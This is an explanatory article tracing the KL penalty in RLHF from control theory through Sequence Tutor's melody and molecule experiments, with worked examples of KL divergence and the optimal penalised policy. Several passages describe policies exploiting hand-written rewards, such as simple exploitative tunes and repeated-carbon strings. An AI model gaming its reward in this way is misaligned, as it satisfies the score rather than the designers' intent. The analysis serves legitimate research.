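# Origins of the KL penalty toward the pretrained model in language-model RLHF

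## What it means to penalise a model for leaving its starting point

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. It starts with a model that has already learned to predict text and adjusts it so that its output scores higher on a measure of human preference. The score usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. This is called the KL penalty because it is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a quantity from information theory. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes it as the most popular way to restrain such training, used in most RLHF implementations as of 2026.

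The penalty is older than RLHF for language models. It came from control theory, and work on generating melodies and molecules applied it to sequence generation in 2017. OpenAI adopted it from that work for its 2019 experiments.

### Language models and rewards

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the start of a text, it assigns a probability to each possible next token. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text, so the model defines a probability distribution over texts. If "the" has probability 0.2 as a first word, and "cat" has probability 0.05 after "the", then "the cat" has probability 0.01. A program generates text by sampling from the model one token at a time.

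Reinforcement learning treats the model as a policy, written π, which is a rule for choosing the next token. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) plainly describes how to train a policy with an algorithm called REINFORCE. The policy generates a sentence, and a scoring function returns one number for the finished sentence. The algorithm compares this number with a baseline, which is roughly the expected average score. An update then makes each word likelier in the place where it occurred if the sentence beat the baseline, and less likely if it fell short. The arithmetic is almost the same as in ordinary supervised training, except that the policy's own word replaces the correct answer and the margin over the baseline acts as a multiplier. The update includes no comparison with the original model, and a high-scoring sentence becomes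 likelier whether or not it is good English.

Ranzato and colleagues took their scores from formulas that count overlaps with a human-written text. Many tasks have no such formula, and for those RLHF uses a reward model, a network that learns to predict which text people will prefer. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked people to pick the best of four texts, after finding that people could not give consistent numerical scores. When there are two texts, the standard way to turn their scores into the probability of each choice is the Bradley–Terry formula of 1952. *Lecture 8*, from the course that accompanies Lambert's book, presents this formula as the backbone of reward modelling. If the network gives the texts scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance that a person picks A is e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)), so a text that scores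 one point higher than the other has a 73% predicted chance of being picked. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the recorded choices.

The result is a single number that stands for many qualities at once. The lecture also lists faults in the choices themselves, which drift over time and depend on framing. A weakness that matters more here is that the network learned from a limited range of texts, often ones the starting model had produced, so it has to extrapolate when it scores very different texts.

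### KL divergence in a two-word vocabulary

The frozen starting model is called the reference model, π₀. The KL divergence of the policy π from the reference is the average of log(π/π₀) over texts that the policy produces. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

Suppose the vocabulary has two words, "yes" and "no", and each text is one word long. The reference gives each word probability 0.5, and after some training the policy gives "yes" 0.9 and "no" 0.1. The log-ratio is ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.59 for "yes" and ln(0.1/0.5) = −1.61 for "no". The policy produces "yes" nine times in ten, so the average is 0.9 × 0.59 − 0.1 × 1.61, or about 0.37 nats. A single text can have a negative log-ratio, as "no" does here, but the average is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. In longer texts the log-ratios of the tokens add up, so twenty tokens that each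 diverge by this much come to about 7.4 nats.

The average could also run over texts that the reference produces, with the ratio turned upside down. That gives a different number, which is one reason why KL divergence is not a true distance. *Reverse* KL is the usual name for the version that averages over the policy, and *forward* KL for the version that averages over the reference. How far they differ depends on the kind of change:

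| Reference (yes / no) | Policy (yes / no) | Average over the policy's texts | Average over the reference's texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.37 nats | 0.51 nats |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 1 / 0 | 0.69 nats | infinite |
| 0.999 / 0.001 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 2.76 nats | 0.69 nats |

In the second row, the policy has dropped a word that the reference uses half the time. The penalty averaged over the policy is small, because the policy never produces the missing word and so the word doesn't enter the average. In the third row, the policy has started using a word that the reference almost never uses, and the penalty averaged over the policy is now the larger of the two.

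RLHF averages over texts drawn from the policy, partly because training already generates these texts, so estimating the divergence requires only the probabilities that the two models give them. This choice also suits the goal of keeping the policy away from texts that are very unlikely under the reference. It is weaker at preventing the policy from narrowing to a small part of the reference's output. A policy that keeps only half of that output, by probability, and leaves the proportions within that half unchanged has a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. One that keeps a thousandth has a divergence of 6.9 nats, and a large enough reward can outweigh the resulting penalty.

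Textbooks often call reverse KL "mode-seeking" (it favours a model that settles on some of the reference's common outputs) and forward KL "mode-covering" (it favours a model that keeps them all). *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) qualifies these labels, noting that the two directions can favour different solutions when the model is not flexible enough to match its target. Experiments on the choice of direction are narrower than the theory. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports better results with reverse KL when training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematical reasoning, and suggests that forward KL kept the output more varied than was useful for the task. The comparison might come out differently in open-ended writing, where variety is valuable in itself.

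### The penalised reward and its two halves

The penalty enters training through the reward. In place of the reward model's score r, the policy receives

r − β·log(π/π₀)

for each text, where the penalty coefficient β sets the price of one nat. Averaged over the policy's texts, this is the expected score minus β times the KL divergence. In practice, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the score usually arrives at the end of the text while the penalty falls token by token.

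Suppose that "yes" earns a reward of 1 and "no" earns 0, with the reference still at 0.5 each. A policy that stays at the reference has a penalised reward of 0.5 whatever β is. At β = 1, moving to 0.9 and 0.1 yields 0.9 − 0.37 = 0.53, a slight gain, while always saying "yes" yields 1 − 0.69 = 0.31, a loss. At β = 0.1 the same two policies come to 0.86 and 0.93, and the total collapse onto "yes" is now the best of the three. (The exact optimum is a compromise in which each text's probability is proportional to π₀·exp(r/β).)

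The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so the penalised reward splits into

r + β·log π₀ − β·log π.

*Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2017) uses an objective of this form, except that it divides the task reward by a constant c instead of multiplying the penalty by β, which has the same effect. The term β·log π₀ rewards text that is likely under the reference model. The term −β·log π rewards text that is unlikely under the policy itself. The average of this second term is β times the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are, so the term is an entropy bonus, which was already common in reinforcement learning.

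Removing the task reward shows what each part of the penalty does. Suppose the reference gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.4. With only the credit for likely text, the best policy always says "yes", the more probable answer, because nothing rewards variety. With only the entropy bonus, the best policy gives each answer a probability of 0.5, because the bonus doesn't depend on the reference. With both, the best policy is the reference itself. In a full-sized language model, the credit alone would produce one very probable text over and over, and the bonus alone would produce random strings of tokens. Jaques and colleagues drew the same contrast between two of their own training objectives. The learned policy is deterministic when only log π₀ is added to the reward, and stochastic when the entropy term is included too.

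Ziegler and colleagues, who adopted the formula at OpenAI, gave both halves a purpose. They described the penalty as an entropy bonus and as a way to keep the policy where the reward model is valid.

### The other limit, on each update

OpenAI trained on this penalised reward with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that has its own limit on how far the policy moves. The two limits are easy to confuse because both can take the form of a KL penalty, and β can denote either coefficient in the literature. The word "reference" is also ambiguous. The 2025 version of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes beside its PPO code that "reference policy" there means the policy at the time it generated the texts, which need not be the reference used in the KL penalty.

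The per-update limit is needed because each update relies on old data, namely the actions the policy took before the update and estimates of how good they were. The algorithm uses this data to build a substitute for the true objective that is accurate only for policies close to the old one. In *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (TRPO), Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) proved a lower bound on the new policy's true performance. The bound is the substitute objective minus a constant times the largest KL divergence between the old and new policies in any situation. An update that raises this bound above the old policy's performance is sure to improve the policy. The constant from the proof would make the updates very small, so the practical algorithm instead caps the average divergence at a fixed amount per update.

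PPO, introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), is a simpler substitute for that cap. It removes any gain from pushing the ratio between an action's new and old probability outside a narrow band, such as 0.8 to 1.2. The paper compared the options on seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where a random policy scored 0 and the best result 1. Clipping the ratio averaged 0.82, the best setting of a per-update KL penalty averaged 0.74, and no limit at all averaged −0.39. This is good evidence that unrestricted updates can wreck training, but the policies began untrained, so the test doesn't show whether a language model keeps what it learned in pretraining.

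After each round of updates, the new policy becomes the old one, so the limit moves with it. A word's probability can grow by a fifth per round, from 0.1 to 0.52 after nine rounds, without leaving the allowed range. A penalty measured from a fixed reference measures the total change. In a two-word vocabulary, the divergence after those nine rounds is 0.55 nats, and the penalty applies for as long as the policy stays there. The direction of the KL divergence also differs, since TRPO and the KL version of PPO average over the old policy, while the RLHF penalty averages over the new one.

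Later work on language models keeps both devices. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) centres its trust region on the current policy because, as in TRPO, the approximation holds only near that policy. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes the usual RLHF setup, in which PPO discourages large moves from the old policy and a separate KL penalty against the reference policy is added through the reward.

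### Sequence training without an anchor

Researchers applied reinforcement learning to text generators before anyone penalised a model for moving away from a reference, and they too started from a pretrained model, largely out of necessity. Ranzato and colleagues worked with vocabularies of about 10,000 words. At each step, an untrained model in effect spreads its probability evenly over all of them, while a trained model narrows it to about 50. They never got REINFORCE to converge from a random start in reasonable time. Their method, MIXER, first trains the model to predict human-written sentences. It then applies REINFORCE to the last two or three words of each sentence while supervised training continues on the rest, and moves the boundary backwards in stages until REINFORCE covers the whole sentence. At that point, no part of the objective keeps the model close to its pretrained version.

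MIXER raised the summarisation score on ROUGE, a count of overlapping phrases, from 13.0 to 16.2, and the translation score on BLEU, a similar measure, from 17.7 to 20.7. But in a less prominent result, the summariser that Ranzato and colleagues trained on ROUGE scored only 5.8 on BLEU, below the 8.2 of the model with supervised training alone. The gain on the rewarded measure came with a loss on a related one, though both measures count overlap, so comparing them doesn't show whether the summaries read any worse.

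Jaques and colleagues later grouped MIXER with two systems from 2016 and wrote that reinforcement learning overwrote the original policy in all three. They were criticising the designs and did not measure the effect. Their description is accurate for MIXER, but the other two systems partly constrained the policy to stay near the original.

Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues (2016), in *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction*, pretrained a translation model and then trained it on BLEU, with a second network estimating the value of each candidate word. They noticed that the policy tended to become deterministic, which made the training signal vanish. Their optional remedy was to keep a supervised term in the training objective. This lowered the error rate in all four versions of a spelling-correction task, from 17.2% to 16.7% in one of them, and raised one translation result from 27.8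 to 28.5 BLEU. The term pulls the model towards human-written text rather than towards a frozen copy of itself, and it corresponds to forward KL divergence, averaged over the data. The entropy half of the later KL penalty also addresses the problem of a policy losing its variety under reward.

The system closest to the penalty is a chatbot described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation* (Li, Monroe and colleagues, 2016). Li and colleagues rewarded simulated conversations with hand-written formulas. They were concerned that replies might score well while being ungrammatical or incoherent, so they gave half the reward's weight to a coherence term. One part of that term was the log-probability of the reply under the pretrained dialogue model, divided by the reply's length. Apart from that division, this is the log π₀ half of the penalised reward, included for much the same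 reason. On its own, it favours stock phrases, because models of this kind gave high probability to answers such as "I don't know" whatever the question. The second part offset this by scoring how well the previous turn could be predicted from the reply, which favoured replies specific to what came before. The coherence term had no entropy half, so neither part rewarded the policy for keeping more than one such reply in use.

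## The control theory the penalty came from

Li and colleagues rewarded their chatbot for replies that were likely under a pretrained model, which is one of the two terms in the KL penalty. The complete penalty already existed in stochastic optimal control, the study of how to steer a partly random system at the lowest total cost, where a cost is a reward with the sign reversed. In the branch called KL-control, the total cost includes a penalty for changing how the system behaves. The prior is the behaviour this change is measured against, and it corresponds to the reference model in RLHF.

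Todorov introduced this penalty in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (2007) because it made control problems easier to solve. In an ordinary problem, the best action now depends on the best actions later, and a program has to search over the available actions in every state. Todorov instead let the controller set the probabilities of the next state directly, and penalized it by the KL divergence of these probabilities from the ones the system would follow without control. A formula then gives the best probabilities without a search. The remaining unknowns are the expected total costs from each state, and a change of variable makes the equation for them linear.

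*Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009) calls the prior the "passive dynamics" and usually takes it to be a random walk. In continuous systems with Gaussian noise, the KL penalty has a physical meaning because it equals a standard quadratic penalty on energy. In other problems it is only a mathematical device. To find shortest paths through a map of 190,914 internet routers, Todorov set the penalty for each step at 40, high enough to far outweigh the KL penalty. The aim was to make the random walk's influence vanish, since it contained no useful information. Rounding the answers down then gave the exact path lengths, about five times faster than dynamic programming.

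*Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (Kappen, Gómez and Opper, 2009; journal version 2012) contains the formulation closest to RLHF's. It applies the KL penalty to complete sequences of states, called trajectories. The total cost is the KL divergence of the controlled trajectories from the uncontrolled ones, plus the average cost of the states along the way. If each trajectory is a text, this is the penalised reward with β = 1 and the sign reversed.

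Both formulations assume that the controller can produce any transition probabilities it needs. Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar (2012), in *On Stochastic Optimal Control and Reinforcement Learning by Approximate Inference*, objected that this is not generally true. Even in a one-step problem, a controller may be able to change the average outcome but not the amount of noise around it. The objection matters little for text, where the state is the text so far and each choice of token leads to exactly one next state.

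### Deriving the best policy

Todorov and Kappen and colleagues both found the optimum with Lagrange multipliers, a standard method for optimising under a constraint. Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Monte Carlo*, a paper on language-model agents, give a shorter proof that only rearranges the objective. Write x for a text and J(π) for the average penalised reward of a policy π:

J(π) = Σ π(x)·r(x) − β·Σ π(x)·log(π(x)/π₀(x))

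The reward r(x) equals β·log exp(r(x)/β), so it can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β·Σ π(x)·log[ π(x) / (π₀(x)·exp(r(x)/β)) ]

The sum now has the form of a KL divergence, except that the weights π₀(x)·exp(r(x)/β) in the denominator don't add up to 1. Let Z be their total. Dividing each weight by Z gives a proper probability distribution:

π*(x) = π₀(x)·exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Substituting Z·π* for the weights gives

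J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, because a KL divergence is positive unless the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore π*, and its penalised reward is β·log Z. Any other policy earns β less for each nat of its divergence from π*.

Todorov's 2009 paper includes a coin-toss example that can be used to check the formula. The prior is a fair coin, heads has a cost of 1, tails has a cost of 0, and β is 1. The weights are 0.5·e⁻¹ = 0.18 for heads and 0.5 for tails, so the probability of heads should be 0.18/0.68 = 0.27, which matches the value in the paper.

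### Three texts at three prices

Suppose a reference model can produce only three texts. The common text has probability 0.90 and reward 0, the uncommon one has probability 0.09 and reward 1, and the rare one has probability 0.01 and reward 4.

At β = 1, the weights are 0.90·e⁰ = 0.900, 0.09·e¹ = 0.245 and 0.01·e⁴ = 0.546. They add up to Z = 1.691, and dividing by this total gives probabilities of 0.53, 0.14 and 0.32. The three texts contribute −0.28, 0.07 and 1.12 nats to the KL divergence, which comes to 0.91. The same steps at two other values of β complete the table:

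| Policy | Common text (r = 0) | Uncommon text (r = 1) | Rare text (r = 4) | KL (nats) | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.13 |
| π* at β = 4 | 0.863 | 0.111 | 0.026 | 0.012 | 0.22 |
| π* at β = 1 | 0.532 | 0.145 | 0.323 | 0.91 | 1.44 |
| π* at β = 0.25 | 0.00001 | 0.00006 | 0.99993 | 4.60 | 4.00 |

At β = 4 the policy barely differs from the reference, and at β = 0.25 it almost always produces one text that the reference produced 1% of the time.

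Under the reference, the rare text is 90 times less likely than the common one, so π* gives it the higher probability only when its reward lead exceeds β·ln 90, or about 4.5β. Its lead of 4 is slightly too small at β = 1 but large enough once β falls below 0.89. Making a text ten times rarer raises the lead it needs by only 2.3β, so rarity gives limited protection against a very large reward, even if that reward is wrong. If the score of 4 were a mistake, π* at β = 1 would still give the text a probability of 0.32. The derivation takes r as given, so π* is the best policy only as measured by r.

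If the reference gave the rare text a probability of exactly zero, the text's weight would be zero whatever its reward, and any policy that produced it would have an infinite KL divergence from the reference. Todorov regarded this as an advantage because it stops a controller from making physically impossible moves, such as jumping straight to its goal. Neural language models normally give every token at least a tiny probability, so a large enough reward can usually make up for a text's rarity. A text 10²⁰ times less likely than the common one would need a reward about 46β higher to become equally likely.

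The coefficient β sets how much reward is subtracted for each nat of KL divergence from the prior. Only the ratio r/β appears in π*, so multiplying every reward and β by ten leaves π* unchanged, and a value of β means little without the scale of the rewards. Kappen and colleagues demonstrated the effect of the coefficient in a hunting game on a grid of 25 squares, with a random walk as the prior. A hunter could catch a hare alone for a reward of 2, while a stag was worth 10 but required both hunters. Each hunter went for a hare when the coefficient was 10, but they went for the stag together when it was 0.1.

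In larger versions of the game, the expected cost changed abruptly at a coefficient of about 1, and the change became sharper as the game grew. A small adjustment to the coefficient near such a point can switch the policy from one kind of behaviour to another. The derivation holds for every positive β, so β has to be chosen by judging how far to trust the reward, or by trying several values and inspecting the results.

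### From whole texts to single tokens

Training applies the penalty token by token, which is possible because the log-ratio of a whole text is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens:

log(π(x)/π₀(x)) = Σₜ log(π(xₜ | x₍<t₎) / π₀(xₜ | x₍<t₎))

Here xₜ is the token in position t, and x₍<t₎ is everything before it. Jaques and colleagues used this step to turn the penalty on whole sequences into a term for each token. Todorov had described the corresponding term for a single move as a payment. Before each move, the controller sets a price for every possible next state, equal to the log-ratio of its controlled to uncontrolled probability. It then pays the price of the state that occurs, or collects the money if the price is negative, so its expected payment is the KL divergence.

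To see the split in the example, suppose each text has two words, and the uncommon and rare texts share their first word. The reference uses this word with probability 0.10, and π* at β = 1 uses it with probability 0.47. The choice of first word accounts for 0.44 nats of the divergence. The choice of second word, weighted by how often the policy reaches it, accounts for 0.47 nats, for the same total of 0.91.

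The penalty is a sum of one term per word, but the best choice of first word still depends on what can follow. Each first word's best probability is its reference probability times the average of exp(r/β) over the reference's possible continuations, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. After the shared word, the reference produces the uncommon text nine times in ten and the rare text otherwise. The average is 0.9·e¹ + 0.1·e⁴ = 7.9, and multiplying by 0.10 gives 0.79. The first word of the common text gets 0.90·e⁰ = 0.90, so the shared word's best probability is 0.79/1.69 = 0.47. The logarithm of the average of exp(r/β) is called the soft value. It gives more weight to the best continuations than a plain average of the rewards would.

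Kappen and colleagues computed these quantities exactly in their smaller problems by working backwards from the final states. The method soon became impractical as hunters were added, because the number of joint states grew exponentially. The problem is far larger for text, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ possible texts of twenty words. Hwang and colleagues note that sampling exactly from π* is intractable for language-model agents, and that training a policy only approximates it. The formula defines the target, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular network and training algorithm will come close to it.

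### Choosing the prior

The same algebra works for any prior, and each group chose one to suit its problem. Todorov used the behaviour of the uncontrolled system, and so did Kappen and colleagues. In Kappen and colleagues' version, that behaviour could be any process whose next step depends only on the current state, as long as it gave zero probability to physically impossible moves.

Rawlik and colleagues wanted to solve the original, unpenalised control problem. Their method finds the best penalised policy, makes it the new prior, and repeats. Each round lowers the expected cost. Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar had conjectured in *Approximate Inference and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2010) that this sequence of policies reaches the unpenalised optimum. The 2012 paper proved it for problems of fixed length, provided that the first policy gives every action some probability.

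The three texts show how the starting point loses its influence when the penalty is measured against the previous policy. Each round multiplies the weights by exp(r/β) again, so four rounds at β = 1 lead to the same policy as a fixed reference at β = 0.25, with 99.99% of the probability on the rare text. Further rounds push that probability closer to 100%. This penalty, like the per-update limit in TRPO and PPO, does not limit the policy's total movement.

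Fox, Pakman and Tishby (2015), in *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates*, used a fixed prior for another purpose, to reduce the errors that noisy estimates cause in Q-learning. Q-learning is a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run reward of each action and updates its estimates as if it will always choose the action with the highest one. When the estimates are noisy, that action is often one whose reward the algorithm has overestimated by chance. G-learning, their alternative, adds a penalty for divergence from a uniform prior, under which every action is equally likely. Because log π₀ is then the same for every action, the penalty acts purely as an entropy bonus and discourages early commitment to one action. G-learning reduces the penalty as data accumulates and the estimates improve.

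Fox and colleagues tested G-learning on a grid of 64 squares, averaging 100 runs for each algorithm. In the two versions with noisy costs, it beat five alternatives, including the algorithm of Rawlik and colleagues, on bias, error and the quality of the policy. One alternative, which always updated towards the uniform prior, did better than Q-learning at first but then deteriorated, which supports a penalty that starts strong and fades. The comparison favours G-learning somewhat, because Fox and colleagues used five preliminary runs in each setting to choose how fast its penalty faded. Their proof of convergence holds the penalty coefficient fixed. It also assumes that the agent keeps a table with an entry for every state-action pair and tries each pair infinitely often, neither of which is true of a neural network that writes text.

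Fox and colleagues considered more informative priors, such as one that gives a low probability to walking into walls, but they used the uniform prior in all their experiments. They advised including everything one knows about the problem in the prior and nothing more, since a wrong prior can slow learning.

Jaques and colleagues built on both algorithms but replaced the prior with a network trained on data, which they kept frozen throughout. The penalty now served to preserve what that network had learned, which was most of what the new policy needed, while a hand-written reward corrected particular faults. Earlier penalties did not serve this purpose, since the uniform prior contained no knowledge to preserve and the method of Rawlik and colleagues discarded each prior after one round. The control papers supplied the mathematics, but their experiments did not test whether a penalty could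 preserve what a network had learned. Jaques and colleagues tested this on melodies and molecules.

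## Tests with hand-written rewards: melodies and molecules, 2016–2017

In 2016 Natasha Jaques was an intern at Magenta, a Google Brain project whose melody generators often repeated a single note or wandered without structure. That November she wrote a post for Magenta, *tuning recurrent networks with reinforcement learning* (2016), which presented a method for fixing these problems, called RL Tuner, and released its code. She and her colleagues posted their research paper the same month. They later extended the method to molecules, and in the version they published at the ICML conference in August 2017, they called it Sequence Tutor.

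The method combines training data with a hand-written reward because each is an imperfect guide. Training on data alone doesn't optimise for the properties the designers want, and the reward covers only a few of those properties. Jaques later gave the example of drug design on the podcast Talk RL. Training on known molecules doesn't produce optimised ones, while rewarding only ease of synthesis produces long carbon chains that are useless as drugs. Jaques and colleagues also wanted the samples to stay varied. The Magenta post adds that if the reward left out the original model's probabilities, the new model might learn a simple tune that exploits the rules.

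### Rules for a melody

The starting model, the Note RNN, is a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one step at a time and keeps a memory of earlier steps. Jaques and colleagues trained it on 30,000 songs. At each step it assigns probabilities to 38 options, the available pitches plus two special events for rests and held notes. On songs it was not trained on, it predicted the next event correctly 92% of the time.

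The reward came from rules based partly on a textbook of eighteenth-century counterpoint. A melody earned points for staying in key, starting on the key's home note (the tonic), resolving large leaps and including motifs, defined as bars with at least three different notes. It lost points for playing a note more than four times in a row. Jaques wrote in the Magenta post that the rules were neither exhaustive nor necessary for good music.

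RL Tuner starts with three copies of the Note RNN. Training changes the first copy, and the second follows it slowly to keep the learning stable. The third, the Reward RNN, stays frozen and plays the part of the reference model. Whenever the policy chooses a note, the program looks up that note's log-probability under the Reward RNN and adds it to the points from the rules, divided by c:

log π₀(note | melody so far) + (rule points)/c

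Jaques and colleagues reported results for c = 0.5, which they chose because the melodies sounded best to them. This setting doubles the rule points and corresponds to β = 0.5. The penalty for repeating a note too often was 100 points, or 200 nats after dividing by c. This effectively banned such repetition, since the Note RNN would have to assign the repeated note e²⁰⁰ times the probability of the alternative to offset the penalty.

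Other rules had much less influence. A melody whose highest or lowest note occurred only once earned 3 points, or 6 nats, at the end. Training halved the value of a reward for every step of delay, so these 6 nats counted for less than 0.4 when the policy chose a note four steps earlier. Because of this discount, RL Tuner optimised a slightly different quantity from the penalised reward for whole sequences, which counts every term in full.

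### Q-learning, Ψ-learning and G-learning

The first version of RL Tuner used ordinary Q-learning. The value of each possible next note was its immediate reward plus half the value of the best note that could follow. The reward included log π₀ but not the entropy term of the KL penalty, so the learned policy was deterministic.

According to the Magenta post, this missing term led the researchers to implement two more algorithms, which they adapted from the work of Rawlik and colleagues and of Fox and colleagues. In Ψ-learning, the value of the future is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the next notes' values, instead of the single highest value. The policy is random, with probabilities

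π(a | s) ∝ exp(Ψ(s, a)),

where s is the melody so far and a is the next note. If two notes have values of 2.0 and 1.9, and the rest are far lower, Q-learning always picks the first. Ψ-learning picks it about 52% of the time and the second about 48%.

G-learning has the same goal but leaves the prior out of what the network learns. The program multiplies it back in when choosing a note:

π(a | s) ∝ π₀(a | s)·exp(G(s, a)), with G = Ψ − log π₀.

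Substituting the second equation into the first gives the formula for Ψ-learning. With perfect training, the two algorithms would produce the same policy.

### What the melodies showed

Jaques and colleagues generated 100,000 melodies from each model and counted how often they followed the rules:

| Measure | Note RNN | Q | Ψ | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes repeated too often | 63.3% | 0.0% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
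| Notes in a motif | 5.9% | 75.7% | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Large leaps resolved | 77.2% | 91.1% | 90.0% | 52.2% |
| Notes outside the key | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 28.7% |
| Melodies starting on the tonic | 0.9% | 28.8% | 28.7% | 0.0% |
| Melodies with a unique highest note | 64.7% | 56.4% | 59.4% | 37.1% |
| Correlation of the melody with itself one beat later | −0.16 | −0.11 | −0.10 | 0.55 |

The largest improvements came on heavily weighted rules. Jaques and colleagues attributed the lack of progress on unique highest notes to the small reward, and the discount probably contributed too.

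These figures show that the reward changed the model's behaviour, but not what the prior added. To test that, the researchers trained another model on the rules alone, starting from the same Note RNN. Its average log-probability under the Note RNN fell to −3.65, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 38. The Note RNN therefore predicted this model's notes no better than a blind guess among the 38 options would. All three versions with the prior scored higher. Since log π₀ was part of their reward, this confirms that the term had its intended effect, but it is little evidence of whether the music was better.

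Jaques and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to compare pairs of melodies. Across 192 ratings, the workers preferred all three RL Tuner versions to the Note RNN. They also preferred Q and Ψ to G, with no significant difference between Q and Ψ. The study did not include the model trained on rules alone, so it can't show whether the prior made the melodies more pleasant. It also gives little evidence about the entropy half of the penalty, because a listener comparing two melodies can't tell how varied a model's whole output is.

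The G version stayed closest to the prior, as measured by average log π₀, and received slightly less reward from the rules. Its melodies were energetic and chaotic, with runs of repeated notes. Jaques and colleagues suggested that G repeated notes because the Note RNN strongly favoured repetition and G's policy multiplies the prior directly into the probability of each note. G almost never broke the rule against more than four repeats, but it still repeated notes often enough to raise the correlation between successive beats to 0.55.

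Yet 28.7% of G's notes were outside the key, a mistake the Note RNN almost never made. The average log-probability can still be high despite such mistakes, because many very likely events can outweigh a minority of very unlikely ones. G and Ψ have the same optimum in theory, so the gap between them probably reflects how well each network trained rather than a difference in the penalty.

### Molecules and a reward that needed patching

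For molecules, Jaques and colleagues used SMILES, a notation that writes a chemical structure as a line of text. Ethanol is written CCO, for two carbon atoms and an oxygen atom, with the hydrogen implied. Many strings of these characters don't describe a possible molecule, so a model has to learn the notation's grammar as well as which structures are plausible.

Training raised the share of valid strings from 30.3% to 35.8%, but the average score for drug-likeness (QED, which runs from 0 to 1) fell from 0.678 to 0.417. *Molecular de-novo design through deep reinforcement learning* (Olivecrona, Blaschke and colleagues, 2017) describes the experiment and notes that QED was one of the properties the researchers were trying to improve. The reward combined several measures, so a policy could raise the total while one of them got worse.

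The policy also exploited the reward with strings such as repeated carbon, even though the prior was part of its objective. Jaques and colleagues added hand-written penalties for these strings. The prior may have penalized them only weakly because carbon is the most common atom in such data. In Olivecrona and colleagues' model, for instance, the first character is a carbon symbol with a probability of about 0.74. A prior can penalize strange text more effectively than repetitive text built from common parts.

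The starting model was also less worth preserving, since about 70% of its strings were invalid. Olivecrona and colleagues trained a larger network on 1.5 million molecules from the ChEMBL database, and 94% of its output was valid before any reinforcement learning.

The exploitation was easy to diagnose because the reward was hand-written, so the researchers could trace every point to a rule and rewrite that rule. A reward model trained on human choices has no such rules to edit. The experiments also could not show whether a penalty keeps a policy to outputs that a learned reward scores accurately, which later became one of the main arguments for the penalty.

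Later music systems kept some hand-written corrections. *Adaptive Accompaniment with ReaLchords* (2025), which cites the 2017 paper on repetition and collapse, penalises chords held too long, silences and early endings. In *Do Language Models Need Music Supervision?*, Liu and Tang (2026) rewarded a modern language model for following musical instructions, such as a required key or number of bars. They scored malformed output at zero because a fragment could otherwise earn partial credit without forming a tune. On a test set with one to four instructions per tune, training with a KL penalty (β = 0.04) raised the share of outputs that followed every instruction from 16% to about 80%. That measure doesn't cover musical qualities that the rules leave out.

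### Molecules without sulphur

Olivecrona and colleagues at the drug company AstraZeneca wanted to avoid both the hand-written patches and the overly simple molecules. They tested their method on the task of generating molecules without sulphur. A valid molecule scored 1 if it contained no sulphur and −1 if it did, and an invalid string scored 0. Because the task ruled out only one element, good results should resemble the sulphur-free molecules from the starting model.

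One algorithm used only the score S. Another added log π₀ to the reward. Their own method instead set a target for the log-probability of each string x,

log π₀(x) + σ·S(x),

and trained the policy to reduce the squared gap between this target and its own log π(x). The target has the form π₀·exp(r/β), with σ in place of 1/β and without the division by Z. The missing division does no harm on average, because shifting every target by the same amount doesn't change the expected update. That update points in the same direction as the gradient of the penalised reward, so the method in effect includes both halves of the KL penalty.

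They trained each version three times and sampled 12,800 strings from each model. The averages in the last three rows cover only molecules without sulphur:

| Measure | Starting model | Score only | Score and log π₀ | Full target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid strings | 94% | 98% | 98% | 95% |
| Without sulphur | 66% | 98% | 92% | 98% |
| Molecular weight | 371 | 585 | 232 | 367 |
| Rotatable bonds | 5.4 | 30.0 | 2.8 | 5.4 |
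| Aromatic rings | 2.3 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 2.3 |

Trained on the score alone, the model wrote long carbon chains, which are always valid and never contain sulphur. Adding log π₀ discouraged these chains, but the model then wrote small, simple molecules. Each added character lowers a string's log-probability, so this version favoured short strings of common characters, and it had no entropy term to offset that. Training on the full target removed the sulphur and left the other properties almost unchanged.

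The formula for π* explains this last result. Every valid molecule without sulphur has the same score, so the formula raises all their probabilities by the same factor and preserves their relative proportions. At σ = 2, which Olivecrona and colleagues used, about 98% of the strings from π* would be both valid and free of sulphur, at a divergence of only about 0.4 nats. The trained model reached about 93%.

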